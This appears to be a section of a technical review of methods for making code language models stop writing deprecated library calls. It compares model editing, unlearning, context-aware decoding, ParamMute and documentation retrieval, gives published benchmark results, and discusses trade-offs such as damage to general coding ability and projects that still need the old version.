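Model editing makes small changes to a trained model to update one piece of knowledge without retraining it on new data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on three open code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They took the 145 pairs of deprecated and new functions that Wang and colleagues had collected, found public code that calls the new ones, and cut the code off just before each call. For each model, they kept only the prompts that it completed with the deprecated call in all three attempts, which left 905 to 1,401 prompts per model. Each edit used one of these prompts, with the real line containing the new call as its target.

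The methods change different parts of the network. ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit treat feed-forward blocks as stores of facts and rewrite weights in one to five early layers. LoRA and AdaLoRA freeze the original weights and train small extra matrices in the attention blocks of every layer, and AdaLoRA gives more of them to the layers that matter most. GRACE and A-GRACE keep new answers in a separate memory and substitute them when a prompt resembles a stored one. FT-L fine-tunes a single feed-forward block, and MALMEN trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

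The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first three columns show how often the completion contained the new call. The last column shows how often the model still made the same call as before in similar-looking code that involved neither function.

| Method | Edited prompt | Same prompt, rephrased | Different function, same old call | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
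| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| A-GRACE | 96.2% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 97.8% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI (no edit) | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

The third column is closest to what a user wants, since someone who corrects a call in one file expects the change in the next file too. GRACE learned the edited prompt almost perfectly, but the edit did not carry over to other prompts. MEMIT and related methods barely learned the edit. Lin and colleagues think this is because these methods are designed for facts with a clear subject, such as a country and its capital, and the code before a call has no such subject.

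AdaLoRA carried over best but changed about half of the model's calls in unrelated code. Lin and colleagues therefore built AdaLoRA-L, which edits fewer layers. For each function, they measured how strongly each layer affects the model's ability to write the new call:

> importance of a layer = average over its weights of (gradient of the loss on the new call's tokens)²

A small change to a weight with a large gradient would alter the prediction a lot. Layers that score high for every function probably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them and edits only layers that score high for the function in question. An edit takes about four seconds, and a 3-billion-parameter model fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

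Even so, if calls were independent, a model that gets 74.3% of them right would have only a 5% chance of getting ten right in a row. ReplaceAPI, Wang and colleagues' method of swapping in the new name after the model has written the old one, reached 97.2% on different functions. Lin and colleagues argue that editing is better at getting the arguments right, but this advantage seems to be mostly memorisation. An edited model produced the exact original line in 63.9% of cases, compared with 22.8% for ReplaceAPI, on prompts for which that line was the training target. On different functions, the shares were 21.4% for AdaLoRA-L and 22.8% for ReplaceAPI, and ReplaceAPI was also ahead on the other two models.

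### Many edits in one model

After being edited with AdaLoRA-L, the three models solved about as many problems as before on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks with tests. But Lin and colleagues probably scored one edit at a time, while a real library update would need dozens. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, which shares three researchers with that study, applied AdaLoRA-L to whole sets of more than 2,000 prompts per model. The models almost stopped making deprecated calls, but they also lost much of their ability to program. Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 51.8% to 4.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder's from 57.3% to zero.

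Both studies checked the text of a completion without running it. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) ran the code in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*. They invented 140 changes to Python functions, such as renaming a function, adding a required argument or reordering the arguments, so the models could not have learned them in training. They replaced the real functions with the changed ones in a sandbox. They then edited three models of about 7 billion parameters with seven methods, not including AdaLoRA, and gave them new problems.

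Many passing programs avoided the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues looked at problems where the unedited model had used that function. CodeLlama edited with GRACE solved 41% of these problems in at least one of five attempts, but only 13% with a correct call to the changed function. For the other 28%, every passing program did the job some other way. That may satisfy a user who only needs working code, but it makes a passing test poor evidence that the edit worked.

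They also built a set of problems that a program can solve only by calling the target function. No method got any model above 20% on these problems, whereas the unedited models had scored 40% to 80%, presumably with the original functions. Every score is a multiple of 10%, which suggests the set has about ten problems, so only the large drop is reliable.

When the researchers applied the edits one after another to the same model, four of the seven methods fell to zero on nearly everything. CodeQwen edited with PMET wrote "def" over and over. GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone, did best, solving 52% to 58% of the problems that involved changed functions and 81% to 95% of unrelated ones. However, its edits barely carried over to new code in Lin and colleagues' results. The methods whose edits carry over furthest achieve this by changing weights that other code depends on.

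### Unlearning the old call

Editing teaches a model one particular replacement. Unlearning instead lowers the probability of the old call and may leave open what the model writes in its place. The weakness of plain unlearning is that the model can avoid the old call by writing something irrelevant. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, therefore added a contrastive term that rewards the replacement. Their method, CURE, minimises

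> loss = unlearning loss + λ × contrastive loss
>
> contrastive loss = −ln σ(average log-probability per token of the new completion − the same average for the old one)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ was 1. Suppose the model gives the tokens of the old completion a typical probability of 0.8 and those of the new one 0.4. The difference is ln(0.4/0.8), σ of that is 1/3, and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If training reverses the two figures, the loss falls to 0.41. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two apart.

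They tried two existing methods for the unlearning loss. SimNPO lowers the probability of the whole old completion, adjusted for its length. PROD works token by token. It removes the deprecated code's token from the model's own probabilities, shares that token's probability among the other tokens, and trains the model towards the result.

The data to forget came mostly from roughly 9,000 public functions in which programmers had used a deprecated call. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote outdated completions with the new call, and training contrasted the two versions. The training objective has no term for preserving the model's other coding abilities, which Tran and colleagues checked afterwards with HumanEval.

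On StarCoder2, a model with 3 billion parameters, the results for the prompts used in training were as follows.

| Version of StarCoder2 | Deprecated call | Its replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| PROD | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| PROD with the contrastive term | 4.2% | 51.6% | about 44% |

PROD alone mostly turned deprecated calls into something other than their replacements. Adding the contrastive term turned many of the calls into the replacement. On new prompts from up-to-date code, there was less to gain because the four models had originally used the deprecated call in only 5% to 11% of cases. With PROD and the contrastive term, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell by 3% of its original value for DeepSeek-Coder and by 16% for StarCoder2 (from 18.0% to 15.2%). Tran and colleagues describe the loss of general ability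 as minor, but it is large for a method that fixes 145 functions.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* compares eight unlearning methods, excluding the contrastive one, and measures damage more closely. The researchers sampled five completions per prompt and kept a prompt if at least one contained the deprecated call. They chose the most frequent other call in those completions as the behaviour to retain, so the standard came from the model's own alternatives. Gradient ascent trains the model to get the old completion wrong. Gradient difference also trains it to keep writing the retained call. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, with AdaLoRA-L for comparison.

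| Method | Deprecated call | Its replacement | Same call as before in unrelated code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 19.6% | n/a | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| SimNPO | 1.6% | 0.8% | 48.8% | 41.5% |
| PROD | 12.9% | 14.8% | 76.1% | 45.7% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

A score near 50% in the column for unrelated code indicates severe damage. Another method, training on random labels, left Qwen2.5-Coder able to solve only 0.6% of HumanEval, yet the model still scored 50% in that column. Gradient difference removed about 84% of the deprecated calls and changed few unrelated ones, while PROD removed about 62% and changed roughly a quarter of the unrelated calls. Gradient difference changed more unrelated calls on the other two models, where 85% and 76% stayed the same.

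The ranking of methods depends on the settings. Tran and colleagues found that PROD suppressed deprecated calls better than SimNPO, but in the comparison of eight methods SimNPO did better than PROD on all three models. The results may differ because the two studies gave SimNPO's main parameter different values (0.1 and 1).

Functions deprecated after a model's training data ends were much harder to unlearn than older ones. Lin and colleagues found a weaker effect with editing, where changes to six such functions carried over slightly less well to new code. They suggest this is because the model had only seen those functions in valid use. If so, the habit of using newly removed functions, which users most need to correct, is also the hardest to train away.

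### Amplifying the correction at each token

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which needs no training. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the context and once without it, and combines the two probabilities:

> new probability of a token ∝ p(token with context)^(1+a) / p(token without context)^a

The sign ∝ means that the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

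Take a model about to write a least-squares call. With the correction in its context, it gives the new call a probability of 0.40 and the old one 0.60. Without the correction, the figures are 0.02 and 0.98. With a = 1:

- new call: 0.40² / 0.02 = 8.00
- old call: 0.60² / 0.98 = 0.37
- probability of the new call: 8.00 / 8.37 = about 96%

The correction alone raised the odds of the new call over the old from 1:49 to 2:3, a factor of about 33. The formula applies that factor a second time, which raises the odds to about 22:1. In general, it multiplies the shift in log-odds by 1 + a and leaves the prior unchanged. If the correction has dropped out of the context, there is no shift to amplify.

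The formula strengthens a correction's effect even when the correction is wrong. If the user is mistaken and the model had rightly kept the old call with a probability of 0.60, the formula cuts that probability to 4%. It also amplifies side effects. If "stop using `torch.lstsq`" raises the probability of the old name from 50% to 60% just by mentioning it, the formula with a = 1 raises it to 69%. A rare token can overtake both calls. If the correction raises the first token of some comment from 0.001% to 1%, that token's score is 0.01² / 0.00001 = 10, which is more than the new call's 8.

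Later decoders try to limit this. According to *CoCoA* (2025), a fixed strength over-corrects when the context and the model already agree, and a variant called AdaCAD sets the strength at each token by how far the two sets of probabilities differ. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) introduces COIECD, which favours the context only at tokens where it detects a conflict. Neither decoder helps against a false correction, which also produces a conflict. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) similarly criticises these decoders for always leaning towards the context.

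Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on summaries and on questions whose context contradicts the model's knowledge. The closest application to programming is *IntentCoding* (2026), which masks the user's stated intent in the second run and combines several strengths instead of fixing one, because a large value can distort the model's output. It targets ordinary instructions in code generation. No one appears to have tested context-aware decoding on deprecated calls or repeated corrections, although such a test would be simple to run on an open model.

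Anyone running such a test would have to choose what to remove for the second run. Removing only the correction leaves the old calls elsewhere in the project in both runs, so they keep their normal influence. If the software also removes the rest of the project, the formula amplifies the old calls too.

### Switching off stored knowledge

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the same balance inside the network by weakening the feed-forward blocks that seem to supply remembered answers, so that the context has more influence. For each layer of Llama 3 8B, they calculated the share of feed-forward neurons with a positive activation while the model produced an answer. In a band of middle-to-late layers, this share was higher when the answer conflicted with a supplied document than when it agreed. They switched off the feed-forward blocks in the eight layers with the largest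 gap, then trained the model further to prefer answers from documents.

They tested it on question answering, using documents that contradict the model's own wrong answers. The table averages the results over six sets of questions. (The averages in the first row are calculated from the published results for each set.)

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Gives the document's answer | Gives its remembered answer |
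|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight blocks switched off | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Extra training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Both, with randomly chosen layers | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Either half of the method alone achieved nearly the whole gain. Choosing the layers carefully gained about two points over choosing them at random, and switching off ten or more layers made the model much worse at using the documents. The effect was much larger on documents with deliberately false statements, where the share of answers taken from the document rose from 26% to 81% on simple questions, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 78%.

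The same experiments include COIECD, a decoding method, as a baseline. It raised the share on the false documents, which contradict well-known facts, from 26% to 72%. On the six sets with accurate documents, it made no difference on average, with small gains on four and losses on two.

Huang and colleagues did not test code, and their method may be riskier there. Without a document, the fully trained version assigned extremely low probability to correct answers. A model can lose some stored knowledge and still answer a question from a document, but when it writes a program it relies on its weights for nearly everything, including the language's syntax and every function that the correction does not mention.

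### Training on update notes and fetching documentation

Training can also teach a model to use new information. In *ReCode* (2025), Wu, Yao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 examples in which a model had to migrate code between versions according to a supplied update. The reward measured how closely the text of the model's code resembled the correct code. They report large gains on CodeUpdateArena, the benchmark of invented library updates, and say that the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder beat the 32-billion version. Ordinary LoRA training had raised the pass rate on that benchmark by at most 6%, according to Lin and colleagues. ReCode's training teaches no particular replacement, so the next release does not make it obsolete, but somebody has to supply the update.

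Tools such as Context7 retrieve a library's current documentation while an agent is writing code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes one case with and without Context7. An agent had to connect a program to a language model, and without the tool it left out the `bedrock/` prefix required in the model's name. The paper attributes the error to libraries changing faster than models are retrained. This is a plausible example of missing knowledge, but a single case cannot establish a success rate, and it does not show that the tool would stop an agent from writing a call it already tends to use.

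There seems to be no independent controlled test of such a tool, and vendors' figures for their own products still need independent replication. Experiments that put the documentation directly in the prompt suggest the most that fetching could achieve, because the right page always reaches the model. With a tool, the agent has to call it and the tool has to find the page for the right version. Neither step was reliable in the GitChameleon and LibEvoBench experiments. A fair test would run the same agent on the same pinned projects with no documentation, with the tool, and with the correct page pasted in, and would record how often the agent used the tool.

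### Who can use each method, and the project that needs the old call

| Method | Who can use it | Cost | Tied to particular changes? | In a project that needs the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model editing | Whoever has the weights | Seconds per edit, with damage that builds up | Yes | The model favours the wrong call |
| Unlearning | Whoever has the weights | Thousands of examples and a training run | Yes | The model avoids the right call |
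| Context-aware decoding | Whoever runs the model and sees its token probabilities | Two runs of the model per token | No | It follows a correction towards the old call equally well |
| ParamMute | Whoever has the weights | A search for layers, then training | No | The old call must be in the context |
| Fetched documentation | Anyone whose agent supports it | Extra steps and text | No | It helps if the tool fetches the old version's pages |

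Users of a hosted model such as GPT-5.5 cannot change its weights or decoding formula, so fetching documentation is the only one of these methods they can use. The model's developer could use the others, but an edit that suits one customer's version of PyTorch would apply to every customer.

The project from the first section still runs PyTorch 1.7, where `torch.linalg.lstsq` does not exist. An edited model writes it anyway, and the user now has to steer the model back to the older call, against a habit that was trained in on purpose. CURE may make this worse. Its training examples come largely from code that used the deprecated call, and some of that code must have been written for releases that required it. The model therefore learns to ignore the surrounding code, which Tran and colleagues count as success, even though that code is often the best available clue to the version.

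They did not test whether a changed model can still write the old call when a project needs it, and neither did Lin and colleagues or the comparison of unlearning methods. Most of the checks for damage in these studies use general programming problems or code that involves neither the old function nor its replacement. The comparison of unlearning methods also checks which other calls a model still writes in the same contexts, but this measure excludes the old call and its replacement. LoRA might avoid this problem because its extra matrices are separate from the original weights. A team running its own model could keep one set of matrices for each library version and load the set that matches the project's dependency file.
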